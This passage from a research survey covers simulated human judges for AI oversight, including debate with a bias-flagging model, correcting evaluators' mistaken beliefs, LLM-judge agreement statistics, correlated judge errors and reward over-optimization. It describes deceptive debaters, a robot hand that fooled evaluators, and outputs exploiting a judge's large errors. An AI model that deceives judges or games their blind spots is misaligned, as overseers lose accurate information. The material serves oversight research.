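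This is compatible with the finding that post-training makes models less like people, because the comparisons differ. Binz and colleagues compared each assistant with its own base model. Huang and colleagues compared Centaur, whose base model dates from 2024, with much newer and stronger assistants, and they scored single answers instead of probabilities. A strong assistant can become less like people in post-training and still predict a particular person better than an older model does. A current chat model with a known annotator's past ratings in the prompt may well be the better choice for predicting how she will rate the next reply.

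The chat models' answers varied too little for a simulated panel. The standard deviation of the leading chat models' answers was between 53% and 70% of the human figure, while Centaur's was 93%. The number of participants a study needs grows with the square of the standard deviation. A researcher who used simulated judges at 53% to plan a debate study would therefore recruit only 28% of the people required, even if the simulation got the average effect right. A researcher who used Centaur's spread would recruit 86%. These percentages come from games and surveys, and the spread of Centaur's verdicts on AI output could be quite different.

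## What could such a model do in AI oversight?

A model of human cognition could be used to warn human judges about misleading claims, to help developers interpret mistaken ratings, or to replace the judges in trial runs of an oversight method. As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have used Centaur or a similar model for any of these purposes, or to judge AI output in any other way. The first two uses are only proposals. Researchers do run trials with simulated judges, but with ordinary language models.

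### Warning a human judge

AISI and Anthropic both see systematic human error as a weak point of debate, according to the post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. The LessWrong post *Can We Trust the Judge* proposes using Psych-101 to protect the judge. Its author, a neuroscientist by background, wrote it for a job application and then published it to invite criticism.

In the proposed design, two AI debaters, Alice and Eve, argue opposite sides. Alice is an unmodified language model. Eve has extra training on Psych-101 and may use persuasive techniques such as framing. A third model, Bob, also trained on Psych-101, estimates the risk that each claim in the debate exploits a cognitive bias. If the risk exceeds a threshold (the suggested threshold is 0.7), the system either withholds the claim or shows it with a warning and asks the judge to reconsider. The human judge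 rates the truth of each claim and her confidence in that rating, then picks the winner.

The post would measure the judge's performance with d′ ("d-prime"), a standard measure of how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart. It compares the judge's hit rate, the share of true claims she accepts, with her false-alarm rate, the share of false claims she accepts:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

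The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A judge who accepts 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a d′ of 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. A judge who accepts both equally often has a d′ of 0. A d′ of 1 corresponds to 69% correct answers for a judge who rates claims one at a time and has no bias toward accepting or rejecting them, though the post puts it at about 75%.

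d′ separates good judgment from general suspicion. Suppose Bob's warnings reduce the judge's hit rate to 0.6 and her false-alarm rate to 0.2. She now believes half as many false claims, but she also rejects twice as many true ones, so her d′ is 0.25 − (−0.84), still about 1.1. Telling her to be more sceptical might have had the same effect.

The post also proposes calculating meta-d′, which measures, in the same units as d′, how well the judge's confidence distinguishes her correct ratings from her mistakes. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1 if her confidence is as informative as it could be, and the post treats a ratio below 0.5 as poor. If her d′ is 1.1 and her meta-d′ is 0.44, the ratio is 0.4, so a developer should not rely on her confidence to decide which verdicts to recheck.

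Nobody has shown that training on psychology tasks would help a model detect manipulation in a long, free-form debate, so Bob might flag too many harmless claims or miss subtle tricks. Eve's training might produce sophisticated text without real deception. It is also unclear whether measures such as d′ help with alignment or only describe the quality of oversight.

These doubts are reasonable because Psych-101 contains little open-ended argument. Standard training on it is also a poor fit for Eve, since learning to predict people's key presses would not teach a model to write persuasively.

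It is also unclear what Psych-101 would contribute to Bob. The post's risk formula combines a list of biases with weights from published research, but a model like Centaur predicts responses and does not label the biases in a text. It would be more natural to compare its predictions for two wordings of the same fact. Suppose it gives a 75% chance that the judge will favour a treatment if a debater says that 90 of 100 patients survive, and 55% if the debater says that 10 of 100 die (invented figures). The 20-point difference would estimate the effect of the framing. A person or another model would have to write the alternative wording and check that it means the same thing.

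False warnings could be a serious problem even if Bob were fairly accurate. Suppose a set of debates contains 200 claims, 20 of which exploit a bias. If Bob catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 20% of the rest, he flags 16 manipulative claims and 36 harmless ones. His d′ would be about 1.7, better than the judge's, but 69% of his warnings would be false. Withholding every flagged claim would remove many honest arguments. Some correct warnings could also do harm, since a debater can present a true claim in a manipulative way.

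A developer could test a first version of Bob without recruiting anyone, using the debates in which Liu and colleagues tested rhetorical tricks on people. Bob should flag the passages that contain the tricks and no others. This would show whether Bob can recognize known manipulation, but not whether the warnings improve anyone's d′. Measuring that would take an experiment with human judges, some of whom received warnings about randomly chosen claims for comparison.

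### Correcting human feedback

A developer could also leave the evaluator's mistakes uncorrected and try to work out what she would have said if she had understood what the AI did. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) develops a theory of how to do this. It starts from an experiment OpenAI reported in 2017, in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but some evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave it a good rating. A developer who knew what they believed could treat that rating as approval of grasping, not of hovering.

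In the theory, an evaluator cares about a set of features, such as whether a program works and whether it has a security vulnerability. Each feature *i* has a value to her, Rᵢ, which the developer wants to find. The AI's behaviour contains the feature to a degree λᵢ, while the evaluator believes it is present to a degree εᵢ. The behaviour's true value and the evaluator's rating are then:

true value = Σ λᵢRᵢ

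rating = Σ εᵢRᵢ

If the developer knows λ and ε, the ratings become a set of equations that the developer may be able to solve for R. The developer can then use R and λ to calculate the true value of any behaviour, including behaviour that the evaluator misjudged.

The table shows a simplified version of one of Lang and Forré's examples, with invented ratings. The evaluator knows that all three programs work.

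| Program | Has a vulnerability | Evaluator believes it has one | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 2 |
| B | Yes | No | 2 |
| C | Yes | Yes | −3 |

Her rating of A shows that a working program is worth 2 points to her. Her rating of C shows that a vulnerability lowers a program's value by 5 points, because 2 − 5 = −3. Program B's true value is therefore −3, although she gave it 2.

Ordinary training on human feedback doesn't account for her beliefs. If she noticed only one vulnerability in ten, vulnerable programs would get an average rating of 1.5, and a reward model that could recognize vulnerabilities would learn to deduct half a point for each one. Training an AI system with that reward model would do little to discourage it from writing vulnerable programs.

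#### When ratings leave the answer open

Without program C, the ratings would contain no information about what a vulnerability is worth to the evaluator. It could be −5, 0 or even +5, and A and B would still get 2 points each. Lang and Forré call this the ambiguity. Formally, it is

Λ(ker(ℰ) ∩ 𝒱)

Here ker(ℰ) contains every change to R that leaves all the ratings the same, and 𝒱 contains the values of R that the developer considers possible. Λ converts the remaining changes into their effects on the true value of the AI's behaviour. If those effects are all zero, the ratings determine the true values.

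The ambiguity disappears if the true features of every possible behaviour are a weighted sum of the features the evaluator believed she saw in the examples. The examples meet this condition once program C is included, because the features she believes C has are the ones B actually has. She can be wrong about some programs, but she must notice each important kind of flaw at least some of the time. The method therefore cannot show how she would value a flaw that no evaluator ever notices.

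Prior knowledge can reduce the number of ratings needed. In another of Lang and Forré's examples, a child rates stories that differ in four ways, including how scary they are and how much they moralize. Her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to work out what she likes. If the developer already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree, and vice versa, three ratings are enough.

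#### A model that covers the evaluator's beliefs

Nobody has a complete list of the features an evaluator cares about, let alone an exact account of her beliefs, so Lang and Forré ask whether a different model could be used instead. They say one belief model covers another if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the other allows. If the developer's model covers the evaluator's real one and leaves no ambiguity, any solution that fits her ratings gives the true values.

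Their example is a simulated hand that has to press a button on a two-by-two grid. The evaluator cares whether the hand is on the button, not which square the button is in. The developer's model can treat the four squares as different, as long as it also assumes that equivalent positions are equally good. Without that assumption, the model might reward a position and penalize its mirror image by the same amount. The evaluator watches from one side and can't tell those positions apart, so her ratings would never reveal the mistake.

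A covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the evaluator's real model. A covering model that makes more distinctions requires more varied rated examples.

#### Using a language model's internal activity

Lang and Forré suggest that the internal activity of large language models could supply the features. The developer would give a capable model the full record of what the AI did and use the model's internal activity as λ. The developer would then give what the evaluator saw to a second model, adapted to match her understanding of the material, and use its internal activity as ε. A linear formula would be fitted to predict her ratings from the second model's activity, then applied to the first model's activity. This can work only if the same linear translation from internal features to the evaluator's concepts is valid for both models.

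How to build the second model is, by their own account, the most speculative part. They suggest three approaches:

- If the evaluator's only problem is missing information, the developer can use the same model twice and show the second copy only what she saw.
- If she also lacks expertise, the developer can instruct or train the second copy to think like a typical human evaluator.
- The developer can use an earlier, less capable version of the model, which may have some of the same blind spots as a person.

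The version for missing information is nearly the same as ordinary training on human feedback, except that while the reward model learns from the evaluator's ratings, it is given only the information she saw.

Centaur looks like a natural candidate for the second approach. Its base model, Llama, could provide λ, and Centaur could provide ε. Lang and Forré cite the Centaur preprint as some evidence that a model trained on human behaviour develops human-like internal activity. But they also cite research showing that a model's internal activity sometimes indicates that a statement is false even when the model labels it true.

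That finding is a problem for the method. Suppose Centaur correctly predicted that the evaluator would approve program B, while its internal activity still represented the vulnerability. The formula would then treat her approval of B as approval of a vulnerable program, which is the error the method is supposed to remove. Since Centaur kept Llama's general knowledge, this could easily happen, and the brain-scan results do not rule it out. Llama 3.1 is also old by current standards, and it may miss the same flaws that people do.

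Lang and Forré report no experiments. They recommend starting with artificial evaluators whose beliefs are known exactly, so that researchers can calculate the ambiguity and check the result. Researchers could test Centaur on answers whose correctness people often misjudge, to see whether its internal activity tracks people's beliefs about correctness or actual correctness.

### Trying out oversight methods before paying people

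A simulated judge could also help developers choose which versions of an oversight method to test on people. The best-known work of this kind, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), predates Centaur's publication in *Nature*. It replaced human judges with language models to reduce costs and get results faster. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, and most of the judges were weaker models. The gap in ability represented the gap between people and future AI systems.

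The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The judges also answered without help. The study covered nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and questions about images, with 128 questions per task, and used about five million calls to language models.

Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy on every type of task when the adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Most judges also did better with debate than unaided when only the debaters could read the article that contained the answer. On the other text tasks, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than unaided (*p* = 0.037), Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse.

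Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the AI system argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. As an adviser, the system was just as convincing when it was wrong as when it was right. In a debate, the judge was much better at noticing a wrong choice, although slightly worse at accepting a correct one. Using one round of debate instead of three made no significant difference, and neither did letting the second debater reply to the first. Testing this many variations on people would have been very difficult.

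The main weakness of this approach is that a less capable model is not necessarily more like a human. Gemma 7B may recall a fact few people know but fail to follow an argument most people would understand. Some of the judges' errors were specific to language models. For instance, judges from the Gemini family rated GPT-3.5 as a less persuasive debater than its abilities would suggest, which the researchers think may reflect a preference for text from related models. They acknowledge that they used no human judges, and that people may not be able to follow arguments from far more capable AI systems.

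#### What followed

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* later compared model judges with people directly. Human judges assessed claims about COVID-19 and climate change, and debate improved their accuracy by 4 to 10 percentage points more than consultancy did. Human judges were 70.1% accurate, ordinary AI judges 69.8%, and AI judges with human-like personas 78.5%. The paper presents the persona judges' higher accuracy as a sign that they could help supervise advanced AI. However, the personas made the AI judges a worse simulation of people, because their accuracy was more than eight points above that of the human judges.

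The ordinary AI judges came very close to the human average, but they may not have made the same mistakes as the humans. Two judges who are each 70% accurate on two-option questions could agree on as few as 40% of them.

*When does debate help a weak judge*, a forum post, studied five pairings of models on code and logic problems. Debate beat consultancy by about 14 to 16 points in three of them and made almost no difference in the other two. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and when the judge treated the criticism as a reason to check the answer rather than as authoritative. More capable judges were more likely to check. The measured benefit of debate therefore depends on how the model judge responds to criticism, and people may respond differently.

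The choice of measure also affects how much harm an inaccurate simulated judge does. Sudhir and colleagues argue that earlier debate experiments do not generalize to other oversight methods, and propose comparing methods by how much they favour truthful AI systems over deceptive ones. If an honest adviser persuades people 70% of the time and a deceptive one 40%, a simulated judge that is too trusting might be persuaded 80% and 50% of the time. The honest adviser's 30-point advantage would still be correct, even though both figures are too high. The comparison fails if the simulated judge's error is larger for one kind of adviser, for instance because it knows the subject better than people do and recognizes the deception.

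### A human error that a simulated judge should reproduce

People can also become more confident in a wrong answer while trying to check it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, observed this in an experiment with 106 British freelancers. Each participant answered 48 two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery or Lojban (an invented language). They first estimated how likely each option was to be correct, then read an answer from GPT-4 and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, but the participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

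Half the participants also received six questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research. These participants were 73% accurate and the others were 74% accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have given 75% accuracy. When GPT-4 was wrong, participants in both groups became more confident in its answer after reading it, and still more confident after their research.

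Many participants said that they had found nothing to contradict the AI's answer and took this as a sign that it was right, which may explain the result. The guidance was also of mixed quality. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions would probably lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Finding no contradiction can be a good reason to become more confident. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that people researching it find a contradiction for 10% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. They should raise their confidence to 82% if they find no contradiction and lower it to 43% if they find one. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to about 66%. In the experiment, it rose, so participants seem to have given too much weight to supporting evidence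 or missed evidence against the answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. That is plausible, but everyone in the experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. Without a group that researched the questions first, the study cannot separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of misleading or difficult sources. The finding also rests on only 12 wrong answers. Participants were still somewhat critical, since their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose less when it was wrong than when it was right.

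A faithful simulated judge would have to defer to the AI in the same way. Recchia and colleagues found signs of deference in earlier data too. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people using a chatbot answered hard questions better than people or the chatbot did alone. But on factual questions, people who got the answer right exchanged fewer messages with the chatbot than those who got it wrong (an average of 4.5 versus 5.6). Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answer to the rest.

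This strategy can look like good oversight. If a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and the chatbot is right about 70% of the others, together they score 79% without the person ever catching a mistake. The benefit disappears when the questions are too hard for the person to know any of the answers. A simulated judge that carefully examined every answer would not reproduce this strategy, so developers would overestimate how well people could supervise a more capable system.

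Another reason a current language model would probably fail to reproduce the result is that it may know enough law or medicine to recognize GPT-4's mistakes. Centaur, with its older base model, might know less, but it would still need a way to simulate how people did their research. They chose what to search for and when to stop, and the bias may lie partly in those choices. If the developer put a fixed set of search results in the prompt, the simulated judge could reproduce mistakes in weighing evidence but not failures to look for it.

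Recchia and colleagues have published their data, so a partial test is possible. A researcher could give Centaur a participant's first two estimates and notes on what she found, then have it predict her final estimate. The 12 wrong answers alone provide 1,272 cases. The model should predict that confidence rises when GPT-4 is wrong and rises further when GPT-4 is right. It should also do better than a simple rule that moves every estimate towards the AI's answer by the same amount. Such a rule would reproduce the rise in confidence, but not the difference in its size between right and wrong answers.

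The researcher should also check whether the simulated judge correctly predicts the effect of the guidance on people. A simulated judge that picked out the useful research questions and followed them would predict a benefit that people did not get. A developer who relied on that prediction would recruit participants to test a method that had already proved ineffective in this experiment.

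## How many human judgments could it save?

The number of human judgments saved depends on how closely a model's predictions match people's verdicts. Nobody appears to have measured how well Centaur or a similar model predicts people's verdicts on AI output. The available figures are for LLM judges, the baseline a model of human cognition would have to beat.

### How well LLM judges agree with people

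*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) had 11 language models judge the items in 20 collections of human ratings, in a comparison called JUDGE-BENCH. The models received the raters' own instructions where possible. The paper measured agreement on categories with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance, and agreement on scales with a rank correlation. GPT-4o, the best model overall, averaged 0.28 on kappa and 0.50 on correlation, but its results varied greatly between tasks. The last column of the table shows how well a single human rater agrees with the pooled raters.

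| What people judged | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar, natural examples) | Kappa | 0.84 | No estimate |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Chat replies, in categories (Topical Chat) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-990) | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| Generated recipes | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
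| English–German translations (WMT 2020) | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |

GPT-4o could beat the single rater on recipes because one person's ratings contain random variation that a model's ratings don't necessarily have. On chatbot safety, it agreed with people less often than it would have by chance, though people hardly agreed with one another either. Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably help.

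Bavaresco and colleagues found two patterns that are discouraging for oversight. On graded tasks, every model agreed less with experts than with non-experts, and all the models agreed less with people about machine-written text than about human-written text. AI oversight involves machine-written text by definition, and it often involves experts too.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but agreement still varies widely with newer ones. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time on whether a chatbot's reply broke a given rule. This was close to the 88.9% agreement between people, although each annotator labelled only 30 replies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges. They averaged 92% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of preference judgments, but 71% on a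 set of safety comparisons. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched people's preferences between chatbot answers 68% of the time, with a correlation of only 0.18.

### Why predictions alone mislead

Suppose a model's predicted ratings are too high by 0.1σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of human ratings. The average of *n* human ratings typically misses the true average by σ/√*n*, which is 0.1σ for 100 ratings. Averaging a million predictions removes their random error but leaves the bias, so the result is no more accurate than the average of about 100 human ratings. With a bias of 0.2σ, it is no more accurate than the average of about 25.

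The same reasoning applies to experiments. If the bias is at least as large as the effect a researcher wants to detect, no number of simulated participants would be enough, according to *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026).

A bias cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both sides equally, and a high agreement rate does not guarantee this. Suppose people approve 60% of the replies from each of two chatbots, and a model matches their verdicts 90% of the time for both. If all its mistakes about the first chatbot are false approvals and all its mistakes about the second are false rejections, it will predict approval rates of 70% and 50%. A developer would then see a 20-point difference between two chatbots that people like equally.

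In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) make this argument about simulated participants in general and discuss Centaur as an example. They cite a simulation in which a model's labels were 90% accurate, but an analysis based on those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

Hullman and colleagues describe two conditions that would justify replacing people outright. The model must not have trained on any of the situations the researcher wants to study, and its errors must not shift the researcher's estimate. AI output written after the model's training ended could meet the first condition. The second is much harder to establish without human data, and a researcher already sure of it would have little need for the simulation.

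### Correcting predictions with a few human ratings

A developer can do better by collecting some human ratings and using them to measure the model's error. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economics, concludes that simulated subjects should amplify human subjects and not fully replace them. One method for doing so is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The developer averages the model's predictions over many items, then adds the average error measured on a few items that people have also rated:

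estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x*ⱼ) + (1/*n*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − *f*(*x*ᵢ))

Here *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for item *x*, *N* is the number of items with predictions only, *n* is the number of items people rated, and *y*ᵢ is the human rating of item *i*. Suppose a model predicts 75% approval over 10,000 chatbot replies. People rate another 200 and approve 68% of them, while the model predicted 74% for those. The model overestimated approval by 6 points on the rated replies, so the corrected estimate for chatbot replies is 75% − 6 points = 69%.

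Any constant bias appears in both terms and cancels out. The measured error will be misleading unless the developer chooses the 200 replies at random from the same source as the others and has not trained the model on them. The result is also a single average, which can hide disagreement between groups of raters.

#### What 200 ratings become worth

The correction adds random error of its own. If the predictions are poor, this can outweigh what they contribute, and the developer would do better to ignore them. A later version of the method, PPI++, therefore adjusts how much the predictions count, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) explains. For an average, this amounts to choosing a weight *w*:

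estimate = average human rating + *w* × (average prediction for all items − average prediction for rated items)

A weight of 1 gives the ordinary correction when unrated items are plentiful, and a weight of 0 leaves out the predictions. With the best weight, *n* human ratings combined with predictions give an estimate as precise as *n*/(1 − ρ²) human ratings alone, where ρ is the correlation between predictions and ratings. The table applies this to 200 human ratings. The middle column assumes that predictions vary as much as ratings do.

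| Correlation | Worth with a weight of 1 | Worth with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 (GPT-5.2, above) | 122 | 207 |
| 0.3 | 143 | 220 |
| 0.6 | 250 | 312 |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 1,050 |

One expert review cost $86 in GDPval. At that price, a correlation of 0.6 would save about $9,700 on a study with 200 reviews, while GPT-5.2's correlation of 0.18 would save about $600. A weight of 1 would be best if a model's predicted probabilities of approval were accurate. Centaur's training rewards accurate probabilities, which could help, but nobody has checked whether they are accurate for AI output.

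Disagreement between raters limits how accurately any model can predict their ratings. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. If there are two equally common verdicts and the experts judge independently, their ratings have a correlation of 0.42. The best possible prediction from the work alone would then have a correlation of √0.42, or 0.65, with a single expert's rating. With predictions that good, 200 human ratings would be worth about 345 ratings without them. A model could reach a correlation of 0.9 only on a task where two raters agreed at least 90% of the time.

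The predictions also have to depend on the items being rated. Centaur predicted programmers' ratings of code readability almost as well without seeing the code as with it, probably because it relied on how leniently each person rated. Knowing how lenient raters are doesn't help much in judging code that nobody has rated, so a correlation based on leniency would save few human ratings.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if an LLM judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no correction of this type can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's tests were even smaller. This limit might not apply to a model that predicts people's verdicts, including their mistakes, because comparing capabilities makes most sense for a judge that is meant to be correct. Disagreement between raters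 would still restrict the savings from such a model.

### How many reviews to keep

The figures in the table assume an unlimited supply of predictions. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, worked out how many human reviews a study needs when the supply is limited. Researchers often check that an LLM judge agrees with experts on a sample, then discard the experts' ratings and rely on the judge alone. Kim proposes keeping those ratings as the main evidence and using the judge to make them go further. For a simple average, the formula can be written as:

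1/*n*\* = (1 − ρ²)/*n* + ρ²/*N*

Here *n*\* is the number of ratings an all-human study would need, *n* is the number of human reviews in the new design, and *N* is the total number of items the LLM rates, including those that people also review. Suppose an all-human study would need 200 ratings and the correlation ρ is 0.84, so ρ² is 0.70. The new design needs 65 human reviews with 2,000 LLM ratings, and about 92 with 400. The number of human reviews cannot fall below *n*\*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here, however many items the LLM rates.

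Extra LLM ratings help much less when the judge is weak. For a study that would need 100 human ratings, doubling the LLM ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings needed from 33 to 25 if ρ² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if it is 0.1. Kim points out that even a weak judge reduces the number somewhat, so a judge can be used without high agreement.

Reviewers' time is most useful where the judge is least reliable. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of a conversation. In her example, a study has 500 items of a kind the judge predicts well (ρ² of 0.8) and 500 of a kind it predicts poorly (0.3). The design that matches the precision of 200 human ratings with the fewest reviews uses 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second. A design with 150 and 45 is no more precise, although it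 uses more than twice as many reviews. But the best allocation saves at most about 13% of reviews compared with an even spread in Kim's examples, and barely 2% when ρ² is 0.6 for one kind and 0.3 for the other.

The main practical risk is an over-optimistic pilot study. If a developer plans for a ρ² of 0.70 and collects 65 human ratings and 2,000 LLM ratings, but the true value is 0.40, the study will be only as precise as one with 106 human ratings, instead of the planned 200. The estimate would still be unbiased, but the study could easily miss a real difference between two systems. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value. Her method treats human ratings as the standard and does not address unreliable raters.

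### Letting the model decide only when it is confident

The methods described so far estimate averages, but sometimes a developer needs a verdict on every item, for example to choose which replies to use in training. *Trust or Escalate* (2025) proposes selective evaluation, in which a judge decides only when it is confident enough. The developer can pass the remaining items to people.

The developer first chooses an acceptable rate of disagreement between the simulated judge and people, such as 10%, and collects a small set of comparisons that people have already judged. The simulated judge assigns a confidence to each one. Starting with a very strict confidence threshold, the developer calculates the highest disagreement rate reasonably consistent with the results for comparisons above it. If that rate is below 10%, the developer lowers the threshold and repeats the test until a threshold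 fails, then uses the last one that passed. For example, 5 disagreements in 100 comparisons would give an upper limit of about 9% (at 90% confidence) and pass, while 7 would fail.

The judge is then guaranteed, with high probability, to agree with the human majority on at least 90% of the comparisons it decides. This holds for a judge of any quality, but a poor judge decides fewer comparisons.

The researchers tested a sequence of three models on people's preferences between summaries. Mistral-7B judged first and passed difficult comparisons to GPT-3.5, which could pass them to GPT-4. With a target of 90% agreement with people, the three models decided 55.7% of the comparisons and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to decide every comparison. The three models could decide 96% of comparisons with a target of 70% agreement, but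 only 29% with a target of 95%. On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, they decided 79% of comparisons and agreed with people on more than 80% of those.

At the 90% target, people would still have to judge about 4,430 of every 10,000 comparisons, plus those used to set the threshold. Newer AI judges might leave fewer for people.

The method needs a good measure of confidence, and GPT-4's own probabilities were far too high. The researchers instead simulated five annotators by giving the model five examples of each person's preferences, then averaged the results. On one dataset, this reduced the average gap between confidence and actual agreement from 0.217 to 0.095. But when they replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, the gap still fell to 0.113, so about 85% of the improvement came from varying the examples, not from information about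 what people preferred. On the summaries, the share was about 75%. Centaur might provide better confidence estimates because it learned from people's actual choices, but nobody has tested it in this role.

The guarantee applies only to comparisons like those used to set the threshold, so a developer would need new human verdicts for a very different AI system. It limits how often the judge disagrees with people, but not the direction of its mistakes. If the judge decides 5,570 comparisons and gets 9% wrong, all of those mistakes (about 500) could favour the longer answer. A developer who wanted to compare two systems could have people recheck a random sample of the automated verdicts, then apply the correction described above.

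### A thousand simulated judges are not a thousand opinions

Adding more simulated judges might seem to be a cheap way to reduce errors. It works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges a panel of *k* is worth when their errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how correlated the errors of nine language models from seven model families were. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a judgment counted as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. The errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about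 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

People's errors are also correlated, but less strongly. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, depending on the dataset. This corresponds to an error correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

More accurate models still make correlated errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.56 on RewardBench between GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different companies, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Combining six leading models with five smaller open ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges to 3.8. Changing only the prompt adds less independence than changing the model. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to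 check product labels. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

Ignoring this correlation can make a chance difference look like a real one. Hossain and colleagues had five open models judge each comparison under two different prompts, for ten votes per comparison. They repeatedly drew samples of 100 comparisons. In up to 28% of those samples, treating the 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference between two sets of answers, while counting each comparison once did not.

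A panel of raters simulated by a single model is even less useful. If Centaur gives a 70% chance that people will approve a reply, 1,000 simulated raters drawn from it will produce about 700 approvals, but the developer could have read the 70% directly from the model. If the true figure is 50%, all 1,000 ratings are drawn from the same wrong estimate. Simulated raters can still help in planning a study, but drawing them provides no new evidence about what people think.

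The same problem can arise between studies. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, warn that AI systems with the same weights and training data may produce more closely correlated research than people do. A safety assessment that treats the results as independent could be badly wrong even if no single result is. Suppose a developer tests an oversight method in three studies, each with a 10% chance of giving a falsely reassuring result. If the errors are independent, all three will mislead the developer 0.1% of the time. If all three use the same simulated judge and any error comes from a blind spot in that judge, they will all mislead the developer 10% of the time. Having people rate a random sample of each study's material would give the developer a chance to discover the blind spot.

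## What happens when an AI system is trained to please the simulated judge?

A judge can be accurate on average and still be a bad target for training. Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on ordinary outputs, but training pushes the system toward the outputs the judge scores highest, which tend to be ones it overrates. This can lead to over-optimization, where the judge's score keeps rising after true quality has stopped improving. Centaur and similar models are untested in this role, so the evidence comes from reward models, LLM judges and simulated users.

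### Choosing the best of 100 outputs

Suppose the true quality of a system's outputs is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is the true quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. A developer generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest score.

The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen output has an expected score of about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of such a score is real:

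expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

True quality and the judge's error both have variance 1, so on average half of the chosen output's score is error, and its expected true quality is about 1.8. The judge therefore overrates the chosen output by about 1.8 points on average, even though its average error across all outputs is zero. Choosing by true quality would have given an expected quality of 2.5.

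The developer still gains from using this judge and would gain more by searching more outputs. That can change if the judge sometimes makes very large errors. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a feature that adds 10 points to its score, regardless of its quality.

| Outputs searched | Score, normal errors | Quality, normal errors | Score, with rare large errors | Quality, with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
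| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 1.1 |

An output with this feature almost always wins, though its quality is often close to average. Searching 1,000 outputs instead of 100 therefore doubles the winning score but lowers the winning output's quality. An ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem, because the rare errors only lower the correlation between score and quality from 0.71 to 0.69.

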